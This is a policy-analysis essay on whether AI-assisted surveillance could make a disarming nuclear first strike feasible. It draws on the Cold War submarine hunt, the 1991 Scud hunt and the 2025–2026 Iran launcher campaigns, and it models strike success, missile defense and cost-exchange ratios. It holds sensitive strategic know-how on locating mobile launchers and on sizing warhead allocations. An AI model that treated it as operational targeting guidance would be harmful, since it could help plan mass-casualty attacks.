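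Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Navy could identify Soviet submarines individually and had attack submarines following those at sea. He was sure the Navy could do "something quite serious" to the missile submarines at very short notice. This is one commander's recollection of a plan that nobody carried out, and "something quite serious" could mean much less than sinking all of them. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

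The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a truck-mounted intercontinental missile, and was developing the rail-mounted SS-24. That July, a US presidential directive ordered an urgent program to make such weapons targetable. According to a declassified history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the aim was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. An attack that just met that goal would have left a quarter to a half of the missiles intact.

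The hunters relied heavily on radio intercepts. An SS-25 launcher traveled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a security vehicle and a truck carrying supplies and a field kitchen, and the crews had reason to radio each other and headquarters. Satellites could locate a transmission only to within several kilometers, but the content of a single message could give the launcher's exact position if a crew reported reaching "Location XYZ" and analysts had learned from earlier deployments which forest clearing that meant.

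This method required breaking Soviet codes and then watching the same units for years. Long and Green find several hints of success, including a Russian officer's remark, based on Western press reports, that intercepts had revealed the positions of the rail-mounted missiles. But censors completely blacked out the two pages on mobile missiles in the NSA history. The Pentagon also planned a stealthy drone to watch launchers continuously from high altitude, but the Cold War ended before it was ready. The United States clearly located some mobile missiles some of the time, but the public record doesn't show how many it could have hit on a given day.

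Today AI could do much of this matching of radio traffic, images and past movements, provided that crews used the radio.

### The 1991 Scud hunt

During the 1991 war with Iraq, an American-led coalition hunted mobile launchers for Scud missiles. Iraqi crews began firing Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia that January from the deserts of western and southern Iraq. Coalition aircraft patrolled the launch areas and flew about 1,500 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) against the launchers.

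Pilots reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's official study of the campaign, could not confirm any of these kills. It concluded that most or all of the destroyed objects were decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles that looked like launchers on the aircraft's sensors.

Stanley (2006), a US Air Force officer who had served on missile crews, calls the Scud hunt haphazard in *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment* and argues that American doctrine for such hunts had lagged behind the technology. Stanley adds that if even one Scud had carried a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, nobody would remember the war as a victory.

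The Scud hunt became the standard example of how hard mobile missiles are to find. Long and Green think it is a poor guide to a nuclear war, for several reasons:

- The United States had not mapped the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places before the war, as it could with a nuclear force that it had watched for years.
- Iraqi crews took their orders by landline and courier, which gave radio interceptors little to work with. A nuclear state would be reluctant to control its weapons so slowly.
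- A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, so it is easier to move and harder to detect.
- The coalition attacked with fighter-bombers and conventional bombs. An attacker using nuclear missiles would arrive sooner and could tolerate more doubt about each launcher's position.
- Scuds were mainly a political threat to the coalition, so its pilots took few risks to find them.

Long and Green also cited technologies the United States developed after 1991, including stealth drones, faster ways of locating radio signals, and ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks. They argued that stealth drones could follow mobile launchers in real time in countries with limited air defenses, such as Iran. Two wars have since tested that idea, although Iran's missiles were conventional.

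### Israel's strikes in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the war lasted until June 24. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, counts more than 570 Iranian ballistic missiles that Israel, the United States and Gulf states had to defend against. Israel tried to reduce the number Iran could fire by destroying its launchers.

Israel had begun preparing more than a year earlier. According to FPRI (2025), another American think tank, Israel targeted Iran's best air defenses after the two countries first exchanged fire in 2024. It destroyed more early-warning radars in the opening strikes of the war and controlled the air for the rest of the war. Iran could show only the wreckage of one Israeli drone and one American cruise missile as evidence of success.

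By June 16, the Israeli military claimed to have destroyed more than 100 launchers, according to a news report that FPRI cites. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later said that Israel had destroyed most of Iran's launchers, many minutes before they could fire, The Jerusalem Post reported. Both claims come from the attacker. In early 2026, the Israeli military said it had destroyed about 200 launchers and disabled dozens more since June 2025, according to Kurdistan24's *Israeli Strikes Halve Iran's Ballistic Missile Launchers, The New York Times Reports*, but that total includes launchers hit in the second war.

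Spies probably helped, though the public evidence is indirect. President Trump said that Israeli agents had visited the bombed nuclear site at Fordow (Institute for the Study of War, 2025). If Israel could get agents to Fordow, it may also have had informants who knew where missile units hid, but that is a guess.

Iran had far fewer launchers than missiles, so launchers were the better target. *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* (Jewish Institute for National Security of America, 2026) identifies launcher losses as the main limit on Iran's daily fire in both wars. An attacker could therefore reduce the number of missiles arriving each day without finding where Iran stored its missiles.

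### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The second war began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran together. A ceasefire in early April stopped the main fighting. Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometers, nearly four times the area of Iraq. It kept many of its launchers in "missile cities", networks of tunnels under mountains.

*The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews*, a Financial Times article in the Irish Times, describes how the hunt worked. A crew of perhaps five to ten soldiers loaded the missile and entered its flight data underground, because every minute in the open increased the danger. They then drove to a launch site. At a prepared site they could set up and fire in as little as 10 minutes, but on a roadside or in a field they might need another 30 minutes. Drones circling overhead caught some launchers as they came out of the tunnels. The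 attackers also collapsed some entrances, apparently to force crews through the few they were watching.

If the crew managed to fire, satellites detected the heat of the launch and sent the position to drones, jets and missile units within range. The crew then had to pack up and hide a vehicle that could be 20 meters long. Iran responded by spreading launchers around the countryside in barns and thickets and under bridges. But trucks still had to bring each launcher new missiles, and those trucks could lead the hunters to it.

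In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said that AI was helping his forces sort through large amounts of data and do work that had taken hours or days in much less time. He said that people still made the final decision to strike. According to Martin Chomsky's *U.S. military commander reveals how artificial intelligence is used to accelerate targeting*, the main tool was Maven, a Pentagon system developed with the software company Palantir. Maven searches large data sets for possible targets and helps planners decide which to hit first. Parts of it reportedly rely on models from the AI company Anthropic.

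American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by then, and the Pentagon's count passed 11,000 after five weeks. These totals are poor evidence of AI's ability to find hidden launchers, because they also include factories, bases and ships. Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, counts more than 80 missile and drone industry sites that Israel and the United States targeted between 2024 and 2026. A factory doesn't move, so planners can build a file on it over years. AI can help them work through thousands of such files quickly, which is easier than finding a launcher truck hidden in a barn.

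AI probably contributed most to the hunt for launchers by saving time. 19FortyFive's *Iran's Missile Attacks Dropped 90%* describes a network, increasingly supported by AI, in which American forces can hit a target within minutes or even seconds of seeing it. That speed also required an armed aircraft nearby, which was possible because Iran had lost control of its airspace. Over a country with working air defenses, the same software might identify the same targets with nothing close enough to hit them. The initial sightings also relied heavily on drones watching known tunnel exits and on satellites detecting missile launches, which are hot enough to spot without advanced AI.

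Iranian missile fire fell quickly, then plateaued. According to The Irish Times, the number of ballistic missiles fired at the United Arab Emirates dropped from as many as 165 on the first day to seven on March 5. JINSA predicted that week that Iran could lose the ability to fire ballistic missiles at Israel within days.

That forecast was wrong. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), based on Bloomberg's reporting, found that Israel's estimate of the share of launchers destroyed had barely risen in a week, from 60 percent to about two-thirds. Iranian fire at Gulf countries had leveled off at about 21 ballistic missiles a day. At the start of April, Israel thought Iran still had more than 1,000 missiles that could reach it. Iran was firing some from dozens of tunnel silos in remote mountains, according to South China Morning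 Post's *Israel estimates 1,000 Iranian missiles still threaten it*.

A plateau like this makes sense if the easiest launchers to find are hit first. Those that survive are more likely to have careful crews or good hiding places, so the loss rate will be lower in the second week than in the first. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that Iran was also saving its launchers by firing less often and using more drones. If so, fewer launchers were destroyed than the fall in missile fire implied, and the crews that stopped firing became harder to find.

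### How many launchers survived

Estimates of Iran's losses diverged more as the war went on, largely because officials were counting different things. On March 11 the Israeli chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said that a third of about 500 launchers had been destroyed and another third disabled, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026). Iran might repair or dig out some of the disabled launchers.

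Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (2026) reports that in early April, American intelligence thought about half of the launchers were intact, while the Israeli military thought only 20 to 25 percent still worked. The Israeli figure was lower because it excluded launchers trapped in bombed tunnels, which the American figure included. If Iran had started with 500 launchers, the American figure would mean 250 and the Israeli one 100 to 125.

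Iran recovered many of the trapped launchers. American intelligence reports said that it could return some launchers in underground sites to use within hours of a strike, according to i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*. Later in April, *US Estimates Iran Has 70% of Pre-War Missile Stockpile, 60% of Launchers* reported that crews had dug out more during the ceasefire. By May, Iran had reopened almost all of its underground storage sites, an American official told the Washington Post (*U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that only three missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz were still completely inaccessible.

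Other estimates put Iran's losses higher. The Israeli military said in April that about 60 percent of launchers had been destroyed, according to i24NEWS's *Senior IDF official*. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that sees a strong case for further strikes on Iran, put the loss at about half in *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026). It notes that Admiral Cooper told the Senate that the press reports of high survival were "not accurate", though he gave no number.

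| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Launchers Iran still had | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Israeli military | 40% | The Express Tribune |
| March 11 | Zamir, Israeli chief of staff | About 160 of 500 working | The Algemeiner |
| March 12 | Israeli military | About one-third | The Express Tribune |
| March 13 | Two Western assessments | 40% | The Express Tribune |
| Early April | US intelligence | About 50%, including buried ones | Israel Hayom |
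| Early April | Israeli military | 20–25% working | Israel Hayom |
| April | Israeli military | About 40% | i24NEWS |
| Late April | US intelligence | 60% accessible | *US Estimates Iran Has 70% of Pre-War Missile Stockpile, 60% of Launchers* |
| May 7 | Unnamed US official | About 75% of mobile launchers | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| May 12 | US intelligence | About 70% of mobile launchers | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
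| May 26 | FDD | About half | FDD |

The American estimates rose from about 50 percent in early April to 70 or 75 percent in May. Recovered and repaired launchers probably explain much of the increase, but the intelligence agencies may also have found that they had overcounted successes. Decoys made such mistakes more likely. American intelligence found that Iran's dummy launchers made it hard to know how many real ones were left, according to a New York Times report cited by 19FortyFive.

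The most recent assessments estimate missile numbers, so they don't settle the argument about launchers. In November 2026, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*). Israeli military officials also thought it had more than 1,500 ballistic missiles, according to Ben Ari (2026) of the Israeli news site ynet, but the American agencies had low confidence in their own figures. A Western official told Bloomberg that Iran had at least 1,700 and was building about 50 more each month (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes*).

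Even if Iran had built 50 missiles a month since the ceasefire, it would have added only about 350, so at least 1,150 of the missiles in the lowest estimate of its current arsenal would have survived the war. The United States and Israel left most of the current arsenal intact even though they had controlled the air for weeks and had AI to process their data.

The uncertainty in estimates of Iran's remaining missiles matters as much as the totals. Jim Lamson, who studied Iran's military for the CIA, told the Wall Street Journal that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information." The Jerusalem Post reported that during the war, an Israeli air force officer said Iran had more than 1,000 missiles left. The Israeli military at first stood by its estimate of several hundred, then conceded that nobody really knew.

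The 2026 campaign against Iran's launchers achieved more than the 1991 Scud hunt, when the coalition could not confirm that it had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Even the lower estimates of Iran's losses imply that the attackers destroyed or disabled more than 100 launchers. The attackers also kept many others underground while the fighting lasted. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* (Secretary of Defense Rock, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that compares the Iran campaign with the Scud hunt and the Allied attacks on German V-weapons, is therefore partly right to treat the Iran result as a recurring problem of hunting launchers from the air, but the results did improve.

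### How far the cases apply to nuclear forces

Iran had to expose its launchers because it was using them to fight. It fired at least 789 ballistic missiles in the first two weeks, and every launch showed the attackers where to look. A nuclear crew might need to fire only once, and until then it could stay in a tunnel where drones couldn't see it.

The attackers also had time to win control of the air. Israel began attacking Iran's air defenses in 2024, and even after the attackers had destroyed as much as 80 percent of them, some areas remained dangerous for aircraft. A similar campaign against Russia or China would be a major war, and it would give the defender days or weeks to disperse its launchers or use them. Long and Green suggest that stealth drones might get into western or central China by avoiding the densest defenses. The Iran war provides little evidence of whether this would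 work, because Iran's defenses were much weaker.

Iran's missile fire at the Emirates fell from 165 a day to seven. That was a remarkable military achievement, but it would have been little comfort if the seven had been nuclear. A Washington Post investigation found that Iran's conventional missiles and drones damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at American military sites. The United States could absorb that damage and keep fighting. A leader considering a nuclear first strike would also need to know beforehand how many weapons would survive. After the fighting in Iran stopped, the attackers still disagreed about how many had.

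But some differences would help a nuclear attacker. Conventional bombs often closed a tunnel without destroying the launchers inside, but a nuclear warhead could do far more damage to the tunnel and to any launchers parked nearby. The attacker could hit every known base at once instead of waiting for crews to come out. Most nuclear states also have far fewer launchers than Iran had, and a surprise attack might catch many of them at their usual bases. Iran trained its crews to operate largely on their own, while a nuclear-armed government may insist on regular contact with its crews, which gives an enemy signals to intercept.

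The Iran war is therefore most relevant to a small nuclear state with weak air defenses, such as North Korea. It weakens the conclusion many people drew from the Scud hunt, that an air force can't find mobile launchers at all. But many launchers survived, even though the attackers had watched Iran's missile force for years, had much better sensors than in 1991 and took the threat very seriously. Several of Long and Green's objections to the Scud comparison therefore didn't apply in Iran, and the launchers' survival makes it harder to blame the 1991 failure mainly on old technology and poor preparation.

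The Cold War submarine hunt is a more worrying precedent for nuclear states. The US Navy tracked Soviet nuclear-armed submarines in peacetime, without having to wait for them to fire. It had no modern AI and relied on a favorable coastline, good hydrophones and intercepted communications. The Soviet Union learned about the threat partly from a spy ring inside the US Navy, a source that other countries may lack.

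## From finding some weapons to disarming an arsenal

Suppose an attacker can find and destroy any given mobile launcher 99 percent of the time, a far better record than the United States and Israel achieved in Iran. Against 100 launchers, it would still probably miss at least one. If an attacker destroys each of n weapons with probability p, and each success or failure is independent of the others, its chance of destroying all of them is:

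chance of destroying all = pⁿ

| Target | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers | 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 100 launchers | 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 100 launchers | 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 100 launchers | 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 6 submarines | 90% | 53% | 0.6 |
| 6 submarines | 99% | 94% | 0.06 |

To have a 99 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker would need a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each one. Submarines are fewer, which helps the attacker, but a single missed submarine may carry dozens of warheads. The probabilities of destroying different parts of an arsenal also multiply together. An attacker with a 37 percent chance of destroying every launcher and a 53 percent chance of sinking every submarine has about a 19 percent chance of doing both.

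### When one mistake saves many weapons

Errors in a real attack would often share a cause. Ten launchers might share a base that no satellite has detected, or a new type of decoy might fool the recognition software everywhere at once. The table compares three attacks on 100 launchers. In each, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying any given launcher, so one launcher survives on average.

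| What can go wrong | Chance that none survive | Chance that ten or more survive |
|---|---|---|
| Each launcher escapes separately 1% of the time | 37% | Less than 1 in a million |
| The launchers are in ten groups of ten, and each whole group escapes 1% of the time | 90% | 10% |
| A single flaw ruins the whole attack 1% of the time | 99% | 1% |

Shared errors make complete success more likely than pⁿ implies, so pⁿ alone doesn't show that disarming strikes are hopeless. But shared errors also make failure much worse, and they are harder to measure and correct than independent ones. If warheads malfunction independently 20 percent of the time, aiming two at the same target cuts the failure rate to 4 percent, but the second warhead doesn't help if both are aimed at a decoy. And if there is a 5 percent chance that the attacker has overlooked an entire base, its chance of complete success can't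 exceed 95 percent, however well it does against the launchers it knows about.

### Silos and accuracy

An attacker usually knows where silos are, so its success depends on whether its warheads work and land close enough. Lieber and Press calculated the odds that two 335-kiloton warheads from an American Minuteman III missile would destroy a silo that can withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch of pressure. In 1985, half of these warheads would have landed within 183 meters of their target, giving a 79 percent chance of destroying the silo. Later guidance cut that distance to about 120 meters, which raises the chance to 96 percent.

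If the two warheads succeed or fail independently, these figures imply that one warhead works 54 percent of the time with the older guidance and 80 percent with the newer. As Ludvik explains the argument, modern warheads almost never miss, so the remaining failures are mostly malfunctions. This makes a third warhead more useful, because a warhead that breaks down on the way does not interfere with the next one. During the Cold War, a warhead that missed would still explode and could destroy or deflect the next one, a problem called fratricide. Three warheads that each work 80 percent of the time would destroy a silo 99.2 percent of the time.

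The table applies these odds to the Russian and Chinese silos, assuming that the missiles stay in them until the attack lands.

| Silos | Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Average number of surviving silos | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 126 | 2 | 252 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Russia, 126 | 3 | 378 | 1 | 36% |
| China, about 340 | 2 | 680 | 14 | About 1 in a million |
| China, about 340 | 3 | 1,020 | 3 | 7% |

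Accuracy could also make leaders less reluctant to attack. According to Press, an accurate warhead can destroy a silo by exploding in the air, which creates little or no fallout, whereas older warheads had to explode at ground level. Conventional weapons may eventually be able to destroy some silos too. Ludvik found that leaders who considered attacking a rival's nuclear arsenal in past crises strongly preferred conventional weapons.

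But conventional bombs leave much less room for error than nuclear weapons. The largest American conventional bombs have the power of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, while the smallest American nuclear weapon has the power of about 300 tons (Lieber and Press, 2016, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*). A conventional bomb has to hit a silo directly, and jamming or bad weather may make it miss. It is also nearly useless against a launcher that has driven a few hundred meters since it was last seen.

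In 2006 Lieber and Press modeled an American first strike on Russia, and their results suggested that it could destroy the whole Russian arsenal. Cold War analysts had used the same kind of model to show that such an attack would fail. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, objects that Lieber and Press's work on disarming strikes assumes perfect American intelligence. If so, the model shows what accurate weapons could do once someone had found every target, and better reconnaissance would make that assumption more realistic.

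### What China's larger arsenal changes

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modeled attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases. Wu concluded that China had a very low standard for effective deterrence.

How China operated its missiles helps explain the result. In 2013 Wu wrote that the launchers normally stayed in their garrisons or in underground shelters, and would disperse only if China had some warning of war. A surprise attack could catch them there, or trap them by destroying the tunnel entrances. Crews could fire only from sites surveyed in advance, so in theory an attacker could disarm a surviving launcher by destroying those sites. These are shared errors by the defender, since one discovery could expose many weapons at once. According to the seminar summary in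 the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, Wu attributed these practices to China putting political control of its weapons ahead of their survival.

China's arsenal has grown a great deal since then. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) cites Pentagon estimates of 200 warheads in 2020, 600 in 2024 and 1,000 by 2030. *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis, 2025) reports that China is also putting several warheads on some of its older silo-based missiles and may have eight missile submarines by 2030. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of sinking each submarine, an increase from six submarines to eight would cut its chance of sinking them all from 53 to 43 percent.

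But Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis‑à‑vis China*, doubt that the number of warheads matters much. They compared about 5,200 American warheads with 500 Chinese ones and argued that changing either total by half would make little difference. They think the limit on an American attack is intelligence about where the weapons are.

A rough count of the warheads required mostly supports them. Hitting each of China's 340 or so silos with two warheads would take about 680. Bombarding the areas around 132 moving launchers would take about 1,050 to 2,100 more, for a total of roughly 1,700 to 2,800. American submarines usually carry 1,100 to 1,400 warheads and the 400 American land-based missiles normally carry one each, so the attack would need nearly all of these warheads or more, leaving few or none to deter Russia. If the United States knew where each launcher was parked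 and could hit it with two warheads, the total would fall to about 940. Better tracking would therefore save more warheads than China's silo construction added to the total. The silos are still useful to China because an attacker who can't tell which ones are empty has to hit them all.

Analysts disagree about how much safer the expansion has made China. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that an arsenal built around silos is much more vulnerable to a disarming strike than its size suggests, citing Israel's attack on Iranian launchers and Ukraine's on Russian bombers. But Prawdzik (2023), in *Wargame Report*, writes that two 2022 wargames at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that a larger and more varied Chinese arsenal was more likely to survive. Variety probably matters more than size, because an error that exposes every silo or every launcher is unlikely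 to expose the submarines as well.

### Hitting everything at once

A disarming strike also has to hit all its targets within minutes of each other, or the first explosions will warn everyone else. If the attacker fired land-based missiles and missiles from nearby submarines at the same time, the submarines' missiles would land about 15 minutes earlier, giving the remaining crews time to launch or drive away. If it timed them to land together, it would have to fire the land-based missiles first, and the victim could detect those half an hour before impact. Attack submarines would also have to sink their targets at about the same time, which would be hard to coordinate because radio barely reaches a submerged crew.

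The attacker can choose when to strike. If it knew the position of each of 100 launchers 95 percent of the time, and the gaps in tracking were independent across launchers, it would know all 100 positions at once for an average of about nine minutes a day. It could wait for such a moment, and software could recognize it immediately. But the launchers would also have to stay put while the missiles were in flight, and in a crisis the attacker might have to act before such a moment came.

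Timing an attack is hardest against a large and varied force. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) describes an attack that destroys a large share of American nuclear weapons as extremely difficult to imagine. The greater concern in the paper is an attack that kills the leaders who could order retaliation. Warheads sent on a partial orbit around the Earth would give those leaders about 20 minutes to respond, 10 fewer than ordinary land-based missiles would.

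An attacker would struggle to show that it could achieve the very high success rates required, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. If a system passes a series of independent tests without failing, a common statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that the attacker would destroy at least 99 percent of launchers would therefore take about 300 successes in a row, and showing 99.99 percent would take about 30,000. Peacetime tracking could provide many tests of detection, but not against launchers dispersed for war.

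AI could run millions of simulated attacks, but they would include only the decoys and hiding places that the attacker had thought of. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy makes a similar point about cyberattacks on command networks. The attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, so it has to build a model of a network that the enemy keeps secret. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI system had located all of China's weapons, or would be confident enough to act on its findings.

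### How missile defense would lower the standard

With a working missile defense, an attacker would not have to destroy every weapon. The United States has 44 to 64 interceptors for defending its territory against long-range missiles, according to Li and Wu. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, 64 interceptors could engage 16 warheads. That capacity is negligible against China's full arsenal but could be enough against the warheads that survived a first strike.

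If the defense stops each surviving warhead with probability d, the chance that none gets through is:

chance that none gets through = [p + (1 − p)d]ⁿ

Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 single-warhead missiles. Without defenses, its chance of escaping retaliation is 0.6 percent. If each interceptor hits half the time, four fired at the same warhead stop it about 94 percent of the time, and the chance of escaping retaliation rises to 73 percent. Even a mediocre defense could therefore make a first strike look much more promising.

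This calculation also depends on independence. A missile can release light balloons that look like warheads in space, and if the radar can't tell them apart, adding interceptors of the same kind may not help much. Li and Wu explain that a cheap decoy may resemble a warhead only from the front, because most American radars would see that side. The American radar in South Korea would see Chinese warheads from behind, so China might have to build better decoys. AI could combine several radar views and spot small differences in how objects move. But Winter-Levy notes that the software needs reliable data on enemy decoys, and that rivals could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt that data.

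A defense could avoid the decoy problem by hitting missiles during their first few minutes of flight, while their engines are still burning. The space-based interceptors in Golden Dome, the missile defense program that President Trump announced in 2025, are meant to do this. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) estimates how many interceptors the program would need. Most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment, so the total has to be far larger than the number of missiles.

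Their Chinese case covers 110 missiles whose engines burn for 190 seconds. If the defense takes 30 seconds to detect a launch and respond, an interceptor traveling at 4 kilometers per second has 160 seconds left and can cover 640 kilometers. Only about one interceptor in 250 would be close enough, so the United States would need about 27,300 to aim one at each missile. Starlink, the largest satellite network in orbit, has about 10,500 satellites. The interceptors would cost about $118 billion to build and launch, and because each would last only about five years, replacements would cost another $24 billion a year. These figures assume a very optimistic price of $1.3 million per interceptor, before launch costs. The SM-3 Block IIA, an existing ship-launched interceptor, costs nearly $30 million.

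Lair and colleagues conclude that space-based interceptors are a poor choice for American security, but under their formula the interceptors look more practical as a backup to a first strike. The number of interceptors required is proportional to the number of missiles fired together from the same area. If only five of the 110 missiles survived, about 1,240 interceptors, costing about $5 billion, would be enough to aim one at each. A state that feared a disarming strike would therefore have reason to worry about a constellation even if it were much too small to stop the state's full arsenal.

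A state facing space-based interceptors would also have cheap ways to respond. Lair and colleagues cite an estimate that a missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were only 5 percent heavier. By their formula, stopping five such missiles would take about 5,900 interceptors. The state could also give each warhead its own small engine, fire cheap unarmed missiles to use up interceptors, or attack the satellites. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that undefended space-based interceptors would cost about 40 times as much as the small ground-launched weapons needed to destroy them. Russian and Chinese anti-satellite weapons are probably much more expensive than the ones in that study, but the defender's costs would still be hard to justify.

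### How many surviving weapons deter an attack

How much these probabilities matter depends on how much risk an attacker would accept. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, joked that it took only a 5 percent chance of American retaliation to deter the Russians, but a 95 percent chance to reassure the Europeans. Wu cites both Healey and McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, who thought an attacker would need to destroy very nearly 100 percent of the enemy's weapons to be safe.

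Healey's numbers give a rough sense of how much the disagreement matters. Suppose an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and any survivor retaliates. The chance of retaliation stays above 95 percent until the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher reaches about 97 percent, and above 5 percent until it reaches about 99.95 percent. For six submarines, the corresponding figures are about 61 and 99 percent. Someone who insists on near-certain retaliation should therefore start worrying about a small submarine fleet long before someone who thinks a slight risk of it is enough to deter.

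*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous systems and AI, agrees with the optimists that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could be enough to deter an attack. According to Press, pessimists think deterrence requires both near-certain retaliation and the threat of damage far greater than the loss of a couple of cities.

American policy has long included damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy could do even if some of its weapons survive. Winter-Levy explains that its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. He says most academic specialists think destroying 90 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would mean little because the rest would still be devastating. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examine whether the United States should keep its ability to limit damage from China. They report that Chinese experts distrusted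 the US government's refusal to say whether it accepted being vulnerable to Chinese retaliation.

The two sides are partly imagining different situations. In peacetime, an attack that leaves five enemy warheads is a disaster compared with doing nothing. In a war, a leader might fear that the enemy will fire anyway. If the enemy has 100 warheads and a 10 percent chance of firing them all, doing nothing means ten warheads arriving on average, so an attack that leaves five could look better. If the chance is 1 percent, the same attack makes the expected damage five times worse. A force large enough to deter an attack in peacetime may therefore fail to deter a leader who fears the enemy is about to fire.

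History gives the optimists some support. Ludvik notes that stronger powers have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear arsenals during crises but have never carried one out. Wu finds that China's adversaries began to believe it could retaliate once it had usable missiles that could move and hide, well before retaliation was assured. But fear of a surviving warhead may not have been decisive, since Ludvik also credits conventional forces, alliances, norms and geography. None of these crises involved a leader who believed that nuclear war was already coming.

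Wu also argues that uncertainty keeps both sides cautious. The attacker tends to overestimate how many weapons would survive because it can't see them all, while the defender knows its own weaknesses. AI could weaken this effect by giving the attacker a more complete picture of the arsenal. A wrong picture from AI could do the same if the attacker trusted it.

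## Whether faster AI research would favor the seeker or the hider

Many of the reassuring findings about mobile launchers and submarines assume that the hider has time to adapt. Stefanick, for example, forecasts steady progress in submarine hunting over 20 years. But AI could also speed up the research and engineering behind new sensors and weapons, and a state far enough ahead might field them before its rivals could adapt.

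### The argument from cost

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the main obstacle to such a strike has been cost rather than physics. AI could take over most of the design, analysis and paperwork that makes military hardware expensive, even without progress in robotics. By the mid-2030s, this might make the hardware about ten times cheaper for the country with the best AI, while its rivals' costs stayed the same.

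The leader could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar and laser satellites would search for submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones would follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop any missiles that survived the attack. A rival could build more missiles, but each one might cost more to build than the leader would spend to neutralize it.

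That last step depends on the cost-exchange ratio, a measure from Cold War debates over missile defense:

cost-exchange ratio = cost of neutralizing one more weapon ÷ cost of adding that weapon

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the ratio is 10 and missile defense is uneconomical. If AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, the ratio falls to 0.1 and defense becomes much cheaper than attack. But Pimpale forecasts a tenfold cut, which would lower the price to $1 million and the ratio to 1, so stopping a missile would cost as much as the missile itself.

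Space-based interceptors start at a much greater cost disadvantage. Lair and colleagues estimate that aiming one interceptor at each of 110 Chinese missiles would cost $118 billion, or about $1.1 billion per missile. An intercontinental missile probably costs tens of millions of dollars, so even a tenfold saving might leave interception more expensive than the missile.

The cost comparison is better for the leader if it strikes first. If it can destroy 95 percent of the rival's missiles before they launch, each missile the rival adds leaves an average of 0.05 missiles to intercept. The leader would spend about $54 million on interceptors for each added missile, or $5 million after a tenfold cut in their cost, plus the cost of the warheads used in the strike. Pimpale's argument is therefore stronger for a first strike backed by missile defense than for missile defense alone. But the leader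 would first have to find nearly all the rival's launchers and submarines.

Adding launchers puts less strain on sensors than on interceptors, because a constellation that can watch a whole country costs about the same whether the country has 100 launchers or 200. The hider may do better by making each launcher harder to see. In Li's calculation, radar-deflecting covers could raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50. Suppose each satellite costs $1 billion and China spends $1 million on a cover for each of its 132 launchers. China would spend $132 million, and the United States would spend $29 billion on the 29 extra satellites, a ratio of about 220 to 1. If AI cut the cost of each satellite to a tenth, the ratio would still be 22 to 1. The price of the covers is invented, and real ones may work less well, but the ratio is large enough that the hider could keep the advantage even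 if these assumptions are well off.

### How much of the cost AI could remove

Pimpale tests the forecast against the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Type of spending | Share of total | What it mostly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Engineers and analysis, plus test hardware and propellant |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts and compliance |
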